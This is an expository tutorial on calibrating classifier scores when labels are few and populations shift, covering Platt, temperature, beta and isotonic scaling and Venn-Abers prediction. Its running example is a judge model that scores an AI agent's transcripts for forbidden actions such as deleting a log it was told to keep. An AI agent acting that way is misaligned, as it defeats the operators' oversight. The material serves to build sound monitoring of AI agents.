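# Turning classifier scores into calibrated probabilities when calibration data are scarce and shifting

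## What a score says, what a probability says, and how the gap is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns cases to classes, such as spam and ordinary mail. It computes a numerical score for each case, and a higher score means that the case looks more like a member of the class of interest, called the positive class. Probability calibration turns these scores into probabilities that match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the messages given a 70% chance of being spam turn out to be spam. Even scores between 0 and 1 often need calibration, because many training procedures produce scores that are too close to 0 or 1.

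The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting and is older than machine learning. *Classifier Calibration*, a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), reprints a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. Fifteen of them put the chance of rain at 40 to 49%, and it rained after eight of those (53%), so the forecasts in this group were slightly too low. It takes many forecasts to detect such an error.

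### The running example

Suppose an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, has worked on 10,000 tasks, leaving a transcript of each. A second language model, the judge, reads each transcript and scores it between 0 and 1 for whether the agent did something forbidden, such as deleting a log it was told to keep. 200 of the transcripts (2%) contain a forbidden action, but nobody running the system knows this. People have labelled only 50 other transcripts, 25 with a forbidden action and 25 without.

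To keep the arithmetic simple, this invented judge uses only two scores. It gives 0.9 to 400 transcripts, 160 of which contain a forbidden action, and 0.1 to the other 9,600, 40 of which do. The scores rank the transcripts well, since forbidden actions are roughly a hundred times as common in the upper group as in the lower one. A team with time to read exactly 400 transcripts would need only this ranking to choose which ones to read.

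Most teams need more, because they set a threshold and want it to reflect costs. Silva Filho and colleagues give the standard rule: act on a case when its probability exceeds c, where

c = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If missing a forbidden action is 19 times as bad as one unnecessary review, c is 1/20, or 0.05. A team that reads the judge's scores as probabilities will review everything, since even the low score of 0.1 is above 0.05, and 9,800 of those reviews will be unnecessary. The actual frequencies in the two groups are 0.40 and about 0.004. A team that knew them would review 400 transcripts, 240 of them unnecessarily, and miss 40 forbidden actions. Together, those errors are as bad as 1,000 unnecessary reviews. Both teams rank the transcripts in the same order, but the first team's errors are almost ten times as bad in total.

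A reported rate has the same weakness. The headline figure from Bloom, an automated evaluation system from the AI developer Anthropic, is the share of test conversations that a judge model scores at 7 out of 10 or higher for the behaviour under study. This share equals the rate of the behaviour only if the judge's false alarms and misses happen to cancel. In the running example, a cut at 0.5 gives a rate of 4%, twice the true rate, and averaging the raw scores gives 13.2%. By contrast, Moreo (2025) proves in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that the average of calibrated probabilities over a set of cases is exactly the share of positives in that set. If n cases have the calibrated probability p, then np of them are positive, so summing np over all values of p counts every positive once.

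### Calibration and the population it refers to

Write S for the score, Y for the label (1 if the transcript contains a forbidden action, 0 if not) and g for the function that turns a score into a probability. The probabilities are calibrated if, for every value p that g produces,

P(Y = 1 | g(S) = p) = p.

The P outside the brackets refers to a draw from some population of cases, so the definition is incomplete until someone names that population. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) makes the same point about its own definition, which holds with respect to one distribution of data. The claim "this judge is calibrated" therefore needs a population, as in "this judge is calibrated on last month's coding transcripts." Someone could check that claim, but it doesn't establish that the judge will be calibrated on next month's transcripts.

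In practice the work has two stages. The first is a large model that somebody has already trained and that stays frozen from then on, here the judge. The second is the calibration map g, a simple function with perhaps two adjustable numbers, fitted on labelled cases that played no part in training the large model. Those cases are the calibration set. They have to be separate because a model's scores on its own training cases tend to look better than its scores on new ones, and a map fitted there would inherit the flattery. The map has to be simple because labels are few: 50 labels can pin down two numbers tolerably well and cannot retrain a language model. (The next section describes the maps in common use.)

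A user who will only apply one threshold doesn't need full calibration. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that for a decision at threshold c, it is enough that cases scored above c are positive at a rate higher than c, and cases scored below c at a rate lower than c. Errors elsewhere on the scale then don't affect the decision. But the relative harm of false positives and false negatives changes, and so does the base rate (the share of positives in a population). Either change moves the part of the scale where calibration matters.

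Calibration alone is also a weak property. Exactly 2% of the 10,000 transcripts are positive, so giving every transcript a probability of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help in choosing which transcripts to read. Forecasters call this the climatological forecast, after the practice of quoting the long-run frequency of rain every day.

### Why good ranking cannot vouch for the probabilities

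The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) expresses it as an average over every pair of one positive and one negative case, where a pair counts as 1 if the positive has the higher score, ½ if the two tie, and 0 otherwise. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

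For the invented judge, there are 200 × 9,800 = 1,960,000 pairs of one positive and one negative. In 160 × 9,560 of them, the positive scores 0.9 and the negative 0.1. Another 160 × 240 + 40 × 9,560 are ties. If each tie counts as half, the AUC is 0.888.

Applying any strictly increasing map g to the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, because g(a) > g(b) exactly when a > b, so every pair counts as it did before. If the judge's scores of 0.9 and 0.1 became 0.40 and 0.004, or 0.0002 and 0.0001, its AUROC would still be 0.888. A high AUROC is therefore compatible with both correct and absurd probabilities, and a paper that reports only AUROC gives no evidence about calibration.

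Flores and colleagues give an example of a model that ranks patients better in one group but is better calibrated in another. They evaluated predictions of death in hospital from APACHE IV, a standard severity score for intensive care, on the public part of a large American database. AUROC, which measures ranking, was noticeably higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but the predictions were badly miscalibrated for the African American patients and had almost no calibration error for the Caucasian patients. The African American group was small, and Flores and colleagues say they lack the statistical power to generalise to the full database, so this is better read as an illustration than as a finding about the score.

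### Brier score, log loss and their two parts

Measuring the probabilities themselves takes a penalty that depends on their values. Two are standard. For a stated probability p and an outcome y of 0 or 1, they are

Brier score: (p − y)²

log loss: −ln p if y = 1, and −ln(1 − p) if y = 0,

each averaged over all cases. (Some papers sum the Brier score over both classes, as Brier did in 1950, which doubles the figure.) Log loss is much the harsher on confident mistakes, and a single positive case with a stated probability of zero makes it infinite.

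Both penalties are proper, meaning that on average nobody can beat stating the true probability. For the Brier score this takes one line. Suppose a fraction q of the cases that receive probability p are positive. Their average penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is zero when p = q, and the second does not depend on p. Averaging these terms over all cases splits the score into a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part, from (p − q)², is the penalty for stating p where the frequency is q. The refinement part, from q(1 − q), is the penalty that remains because positives and negatives share the same classifier score. It is zero only if every group of cases with the same classifier score is purely positive or purely negative. Log loss splits in the same way. Its calibration part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, q ln(q/p)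 + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), and its refinement part is the entropy, −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

The judge's upper group has p = 0.9 and q = 0.40, and its lower group has p = 0.1 and q = 0.0042. The calibration part of the Brier score is therefore 0.04 × 0.25 + 0.96 × 0.0092 = 0.0188, and the refinement part is 0.04 × 0.24 + 0.96 × 0.0041 = 0.0136. The table compares three sets of probabilities for the same 10,000 transcripts.

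| | Raw scores (0.9 and 0.1) | After a perfect map (0.40 and 0.004) | 0.02 for every transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.5 |
| Brier score | 0.0324 | 0.0136 | 0.0196 |
| of which calibration | 0.0188 | 0 | 0 |
| of which refinement | 0.0136 | 0.0136 | 0.0196 |
| Log loss | 0.167 | 0.053 | 0.098 |
| of which calibration | 0.114 | 0 | 0 |
| of which refinement | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.098 |
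| Average probability | 13.2% | 2% | 2% |

The raw judge does worse than the uninformative constant prediction under either penalty. Its ranking reduces the penalty substantially, but its miscalibration adds more than the ranking removes. A perfect map removes the calibration part of the penalty and leaves the refinement part unchanged, which puts the judge ahead of the constant prediction.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, prove the general result that refinement is the loss left over after the best possible recalibration, and that calibration error is the amount by which that recalibration lowers the loss. When they tracked both parts during the training of an image classifier, the two reached their lowest points at different times, so stopping at the lowest total loss was best for neither. They therefore recommend training for refinement alone and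 recalibrating afterwards.

### Expected calibration error and its bias

Many papers report calibration separately, as the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average distance between the stated probability and the true frequency:

ECE = E[ |P(Y = 1 | g(S)) − g(S)| ].

The raw judge's ECE is 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.096 = 0.112. When positives are rare, this weighting can hide a large error in a small group. If someone corrected only the lower group and left the upper one at 0.9, ECE would fall to 0.02, which looks excellent, but the 400 transcripts that matter most would still have a probability 50 percentage points too high.

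Real scores seldom take just two values. With a continuous score almost no two cases share the same probability, so there is no frequency to read off, and the usual remedy is to sort the cases into bins. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, write the resulting estimate as a sum over bins, which for two classes is

Σ (n_b / N) × |share of positives in bin b − average probability in bin b|,

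where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N the total.

On small samples, this number comes out too high for a well-calibrated map because it uses absolute values. Chance pushes the observed share above the stated probability in some bins and below it in others, and the absolute value makes these deviations add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a bin holds five cases, each with a true and stated probability of 0.5. Five cases cannot split evenly, so the observed share is at best 0.4 or 0.6, and the gap averages 0.19 even though the stated probability is correct. With 50 cases in the bin, it would average about 0.056. The running example has 50 labels in ten bins of five, so it is subject to the larger error.

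*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect by simulating outcomes from a perfectly calibrated model, drawing a million samples of 200 cases each and computing the error with 15 bins. The estimates were systematically too high, and the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. The bias also misleads people who use the estimate to choose between calibration methods. Choosing by the standard binned estimate gave the same method as choosing by the paper's best reconstruction of the true error for only three of ten image classifiers, compared with seven for a less biased estimate. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) adds that the size of the overestimate can differ between models, so the bias may not cancel when two models are compared by binned ECE.

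Using fewer bins reduces this noise but introduces the opposite error, because overconfident and underconfident cases in the same bin offset each other. Nixon and colleagues note that a badly calibrated model can score near zero this way. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an extreme case in which the true ECE is ½ but the two-bin estimate can be arbitrarily close to zero. The binned estimate can therefore be too high or too low, and on a few dozen labels it mostly reflects the sample size and the choice of bins.

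*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates calibration error without bins. It fits a calibration map on part of the labelled cases and measures how much the map lowers a suitable loss on the rest. On average, the result cannot exceed the true calibration error, so any bias is downward. The paper also proves that no unbiased estimate exists, even in a very simple setting. For small samples, the Brier score or log loss on held-out cases therefore seems the safer main measure to report. Both are averages over cases and need no bins, though they mix calibration with refinement.

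### Three ways the population can change

We fit a calibration map on one population, the source, and use it on another, the target. P denotes probabilities in the source, Q denotes probabilities in the target, and X is the whole case, here the full transcript. Moreo formally defines the two most studied changes from source to target.

Under covariate shift the mix of cases changes but the chance that a given case is positive does not:

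P(X) ≠ Q(X), while P(Y | X) = Q(Y | X).

For example, the calibration set might consist mostly of coding tasks and the target mostly of web browsing, while the same rules apply to both.

Under label shift, also called prior probability shift, the base rate changes but positive cases look as they did before, and so do negative ones:

P(Y) ≠ Q(Y), while P(X | Y) = Q(X | Y).

Here the agent might start breaking a rule five times as often, in the same ways as before.

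The remaining possibility is conditional shift, which much of the literature calls concept shift:

P(Y | X) ≠ Q(Y | X).

The operator might forbid reading a colleague's mailbox after people labelled the calibration set under rules that allowed it. The same transcript then has a different label, and nothing in the transcript shows the change. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest of the shifts because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in what counts as positive. It expects any remedy to involve new information, such as fresh labels.

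These definitions concern whole transcripts, but a calibration map receives only the score. Label shift in the transcripts is also label shift in the scores, because if positive transcripts look as before, their scores are distributed as before. Covariate shift may not carry over in this way. Suppose that a score of 0.7 goes with a 50% chance of a forbidden action in coding transcripts and a 10% chance in browsing transcripts. If 80% of the transcripts with that score are coding and the rest are browsing, the overall chance at 0.7 is 42%. If the mix reverses, it is 18%. The chance for each transcript is unchanged, but the chance at a given score has changed, so a covariate shift in the transcripts has become a conditional shift in the scores.

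Half of the 50 hand-labelled transcripts in the running example are positive, compared with 2% of the traffic, so there is a shift even before anything changes over time. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives a similar medical example of label shift, in which a study recruits equal numbers of infected and healthy people and doctors then apply the result to the general population. Labelling teams have good reason to collect data this way, because 50 transcripts drawn at random from the traffic would contain one forbidden action on average.

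If the 25 positives and 25 negatives are otherwise typical of their kind, about 20 of the positives and perhaps one of the negatives will score 0.9. In a half-positive population with these score rates, 97% of the transcripts that score 0.9 are positive, as are 17% of those that score 0.1. A map that fits this population perfectly will turn 0.9 into 0.97 and 0.1 into 0.17, but the correct probabilities for the traffic are 0.40 and 0.004. The average probability over the 10,000 transcripts becomes 20%, ten times the true rate of positives. The Brier score worsens from 0.032 for the raw scores to 0.053, while AUROC stays at 0.888.

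If only the base rate differs, simple arithmetic can correct for it, as a later section explains. Whether anything else differs depends on how the team found its 25 positives. If the team searched for blatant violations, the transcripts it found would look unlike the typical forbidden action in the traffic, and P(X | Y) would differ too.

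## How the main calibration maps work

Common calibration maps differ mainly in how flexible they are. A map with one parameter needs few labels but can correct only one kind of error, while a map that can take almost any shape will also fit the noise in a set of 50 labels.

Most of these maps work on log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a score s between 0 and 1 has the log-odds

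z = ln(s / (1 − s)),

and the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds back into a probability. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, while 0.9 and 0.1 have 2.20 and −2.20. Unless stated otherwise, fitting a map means choosing its adjustable numbers to make the log loss on the calibration set as low as possible.

### Shifting or stretching the log-odds

The simplest map adds one number b to every log-odds:

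g(s) = σ(z + b).

Adding a constant b to the log-odds of every case multiplies its odds by e^b. The best b makes the average probability equal to the share of positives in the calibration set. It is easy to find by trial because the average always rises with b. The map assumes that the scores are wrong by the same amount of log-odds everywhere, as they would be if the model's only error were a wrong base rate.

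If somebody had labelled all 10,000 transcripts, the fit would give b = −2.84. The score 0.9 would become 0.345 and the score 0.1 would become 0.0065, against true frequencies of 0.40 and 0.0042. This single shift would remove most of the error, but a shift cannot correct overconfidence. If a judge gives 0.99 where the true frequency is 0.8 and 0.01 where it is 0.2, in equal numbers, the best shift is zero, which leaves the scores as overconfident as before.

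Temperature scaling handles that case. It divides the log-odds by a positive number T, the temperature:

g(s) = σ(z / T).

A temperature T above 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) point out in *CalArena*, a benchmark of calibration maps, that the log loss is convex in 1/T. It therefore has a single minimum, which their software finds by bisection.

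Temperature scaling assumes that the errors are symmetric around 0.5, a score that no temperature can move. In the running example, the upper group should get 0.40, but its score of 0.9 stays above 0.5 whatever T is. Fitting T to all 10,000 transcripts gives T = 0.62 and changes the scores to 0.972 and 0.028, so the upper group ends up further from 0.40 than it started. This happens because 9,720 of the transcripts have labels that match the side of 0.5 their score is on, and changing the temperature can fit those labels better only by moving the scores on both sides away from 0.5.

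Temperature scaling is popular for neural networks with many classes because a single parameter, T, rescales the scores of every class without changing the predicted class. Silva Filho and colleagues say that having only one parameter helps protect against overfitting when there are few data and many classes. But temperature scaling has no intercept to shift the scores up or down, which is the most important adjustment for a detector of rare events.

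### Platt scaling

Platt scaling combines the shift and the stretch:

g(s) = σ(αz + β).

This is ordinary logistic regression with one input. Setting α to 1 gives the shift alone, and setting β to 0 gives temperature scaling with T = 1/α. With α = 1 and β = 0, the map is the identity, which returns each score unchanged. In the running example, α = 1.15 and β = −2.94 reproduce both true frequencies exactly, because two parameters can always fit two distinct scores.

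The formula follows from an assumption about how the scores are distributed, which Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, derive step by step. Write x for whatever number goes into the map. Suppose x follows a normal distribution with mean m₁ among positives and m₀ among negatives, and both distributions have the same variance v. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a given x is among positives than among negatives, is then

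exp[−(x − m₁)²/2v] / exp[−(x − m₀)²/2v].

Expanding the squares cancels the x² terms and leaves exp[γ(x − m)], where γ = (m₁ − m₀)/v and m is the midpoint of the two means. Bayes' rule multiplies this ratio by the prior odds, π/(1 − π) for a base rate π. So

P(Y = 1 | x) = σ(γ(x − m) + ln(π/(1 − π))),

which is Platt's formula with α = γ. The slope depends on how far apart the two groups lie relative to their spread. The base rate enters only through the intercept.

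If the variances differ, the x² terms don't cancel and the log-odds are quadratic in x. On one side of the quadratic's turning point, a higher score would then mean a lower probability. Platt's *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods* (1999) lists this as a fault of fitting two normal curves with separate variances. Quadratic scaling, one of the maps in *CalArena*, adds a z² term despite this risk.

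Whether the scores are normal matters less. Platt's own scores, from a support vector machine, were far from normal, and he argued instead from score distributions that looked exponential. The logarithm of the ratio of two exponentials is also a straight line. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach make the general point in *Beyond sigmoids* (2017) that logistic calibration needs only the ratio of the two distributions to behave like that of two equal-variance normals. It fails when the true relation between score and log-odds is curved, for instance when a judge is overconfident at the top of its scale and accurate at the bottom.

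### Why the input should be log-odds

Platt's scores were unbounded real numbers, so he could put them straight into the formula. Many people now do the same with probabilities, fitting σ(αs + β) where s already lies between 0 and 1. *CalArena* includes this version because scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, implements it. Using probabilities this way is usually a mistake, because logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of the label are linear in the input, and there is little reason to expect them to be linear in a probability. *Temporal Probability Calibration* (2020) notes this assumption and recommends using log-odds as the input.

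The map can therefore damage scores that were already calibrated, because no choice of α and β makes σ(αs + β) equal to s for every s. For example, setting α = 4 and β = −2 gives a curve that matches s in value and slope at s = 0.5, but it turns a score of 0 into 0.12 and a score of 1 into 0.88. *Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2024) notes that if the original probabilities are perfectly calibrated, the error of this map does not vanish even as the calibration set grows without limit.

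The problem is worst for rare events, because their probabilities are all close to zero. The scores 0.001 and 0.01 differ by only 0.009, so the curve just described gives them odds that differ by less than 4%, even though the scores themselves differ tenfold in odds. A case study in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) compared six methods on one neural network, trained on data from which some of the common class had been dropped. Platt scaling had the worst Brier score (0.0245) when applied to probabilities and the best (0.0227) when applied to log-odds. Isotonic regression, described below, scored 0.0232.

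Someone who has only a model's probabilities can use their log-odds instead of the raw outputs, probably without losing anything. When Berta and colleagues compared the two approaches on image classifiers, using logarithms of the probabilities was never significantly worse than using the networks' raw outputs. The exception is a score of exactly 0 or 1, which has infinite log-odds and is usually clipped, for example to 0.001 or 0.999. The clipping limit should be chosen before looking at the labels, because a clipped case lies at the far end of the scale and strongly affects the fitted slope.

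### Smoothed targets

Suppose the judge gave finer scores and all 25 labelled positives scored above all 25 negatives, which is quite likely if the team found its positives by searching for blatant cases. Log loss then has no minimum. With the midpoint of the curve in the gap between the two groups, increasing the slope α moves every positive closer to 1 and every negative closer to 0, so the loss keeps falling towards zero. The fitting program either reports an error or stops at an arbitrary large slope, which gives a map that jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 between the two groups.

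Platt's remedy was to replace the labels 1 and 0 with slightly softer targets. With N₊ positives and N₋ negatives, these are

t₊ = (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and t₋ = 1/(N₋ + 2).

With 25 positive and 25 negative cases, the targets are 26/27 (0.963) and 1/27 (0.037). The fit then minimises the sum of −t ln p − (1 − t) ln(1 − p) over the labelled cases. *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) explains the targets as Bayes' rule applied to new data with a uniform prior over the labels. By the same arithmetic, someone with no prior opinion who has seen 25 successes in 25 trials puts the chance of another success at 26/27.

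Infinite slopes are now impossible. Each target lies strictly between 0 and 1, so each term of the sum grows without limit when p approaches either end. Lin, Lin and Weng (2007), in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, prove that the sum is convex and that a minimum exists. If all 25 positives scored 0.9 and all 25 negatives scored 0.1, the fit would turn those scores into exactly 0.963 and 0.037, with a slope of 1.48. (Lin and colleagues also found a bug in Platt's published pseudo-code, which computed the quantity to be minimised from the wrong targets. Fitting programs should use their version.)

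Softening the targets biases the fitted probabilities when one class is very small. A random sample of 50 transcripts might contain one positive, which gives a target of 2/3 for the positive and 1/51 for each negative. These targets average 3.3%, and the fitted probabilities must have the same average, so the map overstates the 2% rate in its own calibration set by more than half.

### Beta calibration

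Normal distributions run from minus infinity to infinity, but probabilities stop at 0 and 1. Kull and colleagues therefore repeat the derivation with beta distributions, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. The density of a beta distribution is proportional to s^(A−1) (1 − s)^(B−1), so the ratio of two of them is a constant times s^a / (1 − s)^b, and the map becomes

g(s) = σ(a ln s − b ln(1 − s) + c).

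Fitting the map requires only a logistic regression with two inputs, ln s and −ln(1 − s). If a = b, the two logarithms combine into the log-odds, and the map is Platt scaling on log-odds. If a = b = 1 and c = 0, it leaves every score unchanged.

The extra number lets the map adjust the two ends of the scale differently. Near 0, ln s changes quickly and ln(1 − s) hardly changes, so a controls the low scores. Near 1, the reverse is true, so b controls the high scores. If only a judge's high scores are exaggerated, the map can correct them without changing the low ones much.

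Kull and colleagues give an example that beta calibration can correct exactly. A classifier receives k copies of the same calibrated piece of evidence and treats them as independent, so it multiplies the true log-odds by k and becomes overconfident. Setting a = b = 1/k corrects this, and Platt scaling on log-odds can make the same correction. Beta calibration fails when the true curve has more bends than its formula allows. With few labels, the fit can also produce a negative a or b, which would make the probability fall as the score rises. Kull and colleagues suggest dropping the input with the negative coefficient and fitting again.

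### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes no formula for the map, only that a higher score never means a lower probability. Of all the maps that satisfy this assumption, it picks the one with the lowest Brier score on the calibration set. The algorithm, called pooling adjacent violators, sorts the cases by score and starts with each label as its own block. Whenever a block has a higher average than the next one up, the algorithm merges the two into a block with their joint average, then checks the merged block against the one below it. It stops when the averages never fall as the score rises. Each block's average is the probability for the scores in that block.

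*Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (Vovk, Petej and Fedorova, 2015) describes the same fit geometrically. A graph plots the running count of positives against the running count of cases, taken in sorted order. If a string is stretched tightly beneath the points, from the first to the last, its slope over each case is that case's fitted probability.

The result is a staircase in which scores on the same step get the same probability, so the map loses any ranking within a step. The bottom step is 0 whenever the lowest-scoring labelled case is negative, and the top step is 1 whenever the highest is positive. A single later positive on a step at 0, or negative on a step at 1, makes the log loss infinite. Silva Filho and colleagues describe the common fix of clipping the output to between ε and 1 − ε for some small ε. This keeps the loss finite, but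 ε is guessed rather than estimated from the labels. Centred isotonic regression, a variant in *CalArena*, places each step's average at the centre of the step and joins these points with straight lines, which restores most of the lost ranking.

### The same twelve labels, fitted twice

The twelve transcripts below have invented scores and labels, where a label of 1 means a forbidden action. Six of the transcripts are positives, and the two scored 0.20 and 0.80 have labels that don't match their scores. The arrangement is symmetric around 0.5.

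For Platt scaling, the smoothed targets are 7/8 and 1/8, and the input is log-odds, from −3.89 for the lowest score to 3.89 for the highest. The symmetry makes β zero, which leaves only the slope to find. The best slope satisfies

Σ z(t − σ(αz)) = 0,

where the sum runs over the twelve cases. Start from α = 0, where every probability is 0.5. The left side is then 6.67. Its rate of decrease as α grows is Σ z² p(1 − p), here 15.7. Newton's method divides one by the other and moves α to 6.67/15.7 = 0.42. Repeating the calculation at each new slope gives 0.51 and then 0.515, where it settles. The map roughly halves every log-odds.

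For isotonic regression, the labels in order of score are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The first three 0s are in order. The 1 at score 0.20 is followed by a 0, so the two merge into a block with average 1/2. The next 0 is below that average, so it joins the block and brings the average to 1/3. The 1s at 0.60 and 0.70 are in order, but the 0 at 0.80 is below the 1 before it, so those two merge with average 1/2. That average is below the 1 at 0.60, so all three merge with average 2/3. The last three 1s stay as they are.

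If a second reader decides that nothing forbidden happened in the transcript with score 0.90, the transcript's label changes from 1 to 0. The Platt scaling targets become 6/7 for the five positives and 1/9 for the seven negatives, and the fitted slope falls to 0.36 with an intercept of −0.37. In the isotonic fit, the new 0 joins the block below it, whose average drops to 1/2.

| Score | Label | Platt | Platt after the change | Isotonic | Isotonic after the change |
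|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 1, then 0 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.50 |
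| 0.95 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.98 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 1 | 1 |

Averaged over the twelve scores, the two maps change by the same amount, about 0.08, but the changes are distributed differently. Platt scaling spreads the change over most of the scale, and no probability shifts by more than 0.15. Isotonic regression leaves the probabilities at eight scores unchanged but lowers the probability at another from 1 to 0.5. Either the old value or the new one would have badly misled a team acting on that score, and the team would have had no warning, because it couldn't tell from a probability of 1 that the estimate rested on three labels. Platt scaling, however, lowered the probability at a score of 0.98 because of a label at 0.90, which makes sense only if the logistic formula is roughly right.

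The table also contradicts a minor claim by Vovk and colleagues that smoothing keeps every Platt prediction between the two targets. The score 0.98 maps to 0.881, slightly above the upper target of 7/8. Smoothing limits the slope, but the prediction for a score far enough from the middle can still go past the target.

### Penalties that pull towards the identity

Without smoothing, the first of these Platt fits has a slope of 0.87 instead of 0.51. With only a dozen labels, Platt's smoothed targets therefore regularise the fit strongly, pulling it towards a simpler, flat map that gives every case much the same probability. That is a cautious default if the raw scores mean little, but leaving the scores unchanged is a more natural default if they were already probabilities.

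A penalty can do this. Instead of the total log loss alone, the fit minimises

total log loss + λ(α − 1)² + μβ²,

where λ and μ set the strength of the pull. With both very large, the map returns the raw scores, and with both at zero it is plain Platt scaling. The penalty has a Bayesian reading. Minimising this sum gives the most probable slope for someone who, before seeing any labels, held a normal prior for α with mean 1 and standard deviation τ, where λ = 1/(2τ²). A prior with τ = 0.5 moves the slope for the dozen labels from 0.87 to 0.93. As labels accumulate the log loss grows and the penalty doesn't, so the data eventually win.

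It often makes sense to penalise the slope but not the intercept, because the intercept absorbs the base rate and there is seldom reason to believe that a judge's scores reflect the right one. In the running example β must reach about −2.9, so shrinking it strongly towards zero would do harm. Structured matrix scaling, which Berta and colleagues include in *CalArena*, extends Platt scaling to many classes. It applies separate penalties to the intercepts and to the different groups of slopes, and sets their strengths from the number of labels and classes.

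Ensemble temperature scaling gets a similar effect by averaging. Its output is

w₁ σ(z/T) + w₂ s + w₃ ½,

with non-negative weights that sum to 1 and that the fit chooses together with T. The middle term pulls towards the identity and the last towards complete uncertainty. For scores that were never probabilities, such as the output of a support vector machine, the identity has no special meaning, and a penalty needs some other centre, perhaps the map fitted to an earlier and larger set of labels.

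### Binning, and scaling followed by binning

Histogram binning divides the scale into intervals and gives every score in an interval the share of positives among the labelled cases there:

g(s) = (positives in the bin of s) / (labelled cases in the bin of s).

The bins may have equal width or hold equal numbers of cases. The method assumes only that the chance of a positive is roughly constant within each bin. It can therefore follow any shape, including one that falls as the score rises, but this flexibility makes its estimates noisy when labels are few. Fifty labels in ten equal-count bins leave five per bin, so the only possible outputs are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. In a bin where the true chance is 0.3, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.2, and the estimates for neighbouring bins will often be in the wrong order. An equal-width bin may hold no labels at all, and the software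 behind *CalArena* then uses the overall share of positives. Bayesian binning into quantiles depends less on any one choice of bins because it averages over many.

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* introduced scaling followed by binning, which is meant to combine the steadiness of a formula with the simplicity of bins. The method fits a smooth map, such as Platt scaling, and then groups the cases by the map's output. Published descriptions differ on how each bin's probability is then set. Silva Filho and colleagues describe it as the average of the smooth map's values in the bin. Berta and colleagues describe it as the observed share of positives in the bin, which amounts to histogram binning on rescaled scores.

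The difference matters when labels are few. When the twelve transcripts are split into three bins of four, the observed shares are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, and the changed label lowers the top one to 0.50. The averages of the Platt values are 0.22, 0.50 and 0.78, and the same change lowers the top one to 0.64. Averaging the smooth map within bins keeps most of its stability, but also any error in its shape. Unlike the smooth map alone, the averaged map has only a few possible outputs, so with enough further labels somebody can check the frequency behind each one directly. The next section covers how many labels this check needs.

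### Venn-Abers prediction

The maps described so far return one probability, whether it is based on five labels or five thousand, while Venn-Abers prediction returns two. For a new case with score s, the method adds the case to the calibration set with the label 0, runs isotonic regression and takes the fitted probability at s, called p₀. It then repeats the procedure with the label 1 to get p₁, which is always larger. The two values bracket the calibrated probability, and the gap between them measures how much a single extra label could change the fit at that score.

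If we add a new transcript that scores 0.93 to the original twelve and label it 0, it merges with the 1 at 0.90 and the block below, which gives 3/5. If we label it 1, it joins the top step, which gives 1. The pair is therefore (0.60, 1), where plain isotonic regression would have given 1. At a score of 0.50 the pair is (0.25, 0.75), which is wide because twelve labels provide little information about the middle of the scale.

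A decision usually needs one number. Vovk and colleagues choose the p that does equally well in the worst case whichever label is true. If the label is 1, using p instead of p₁ costs an extra log loss of ln(p₁/p). If it is 0, using p instead of p₀ costs ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p)). Setting the two equal gives

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁).

For the transcript with a score of 0.93, the merged value is 0.71. The merged value can never be exactly 0 or 1, so the method also avoids the infinite log loss of isotonic regression without an arbitrary ε. Vovk and colleagues prove that the member of the pair computed with the true label is perfectly calibrated. But the user doesn't know which member that is, and the guarantee doesn't carry over to the merged value.

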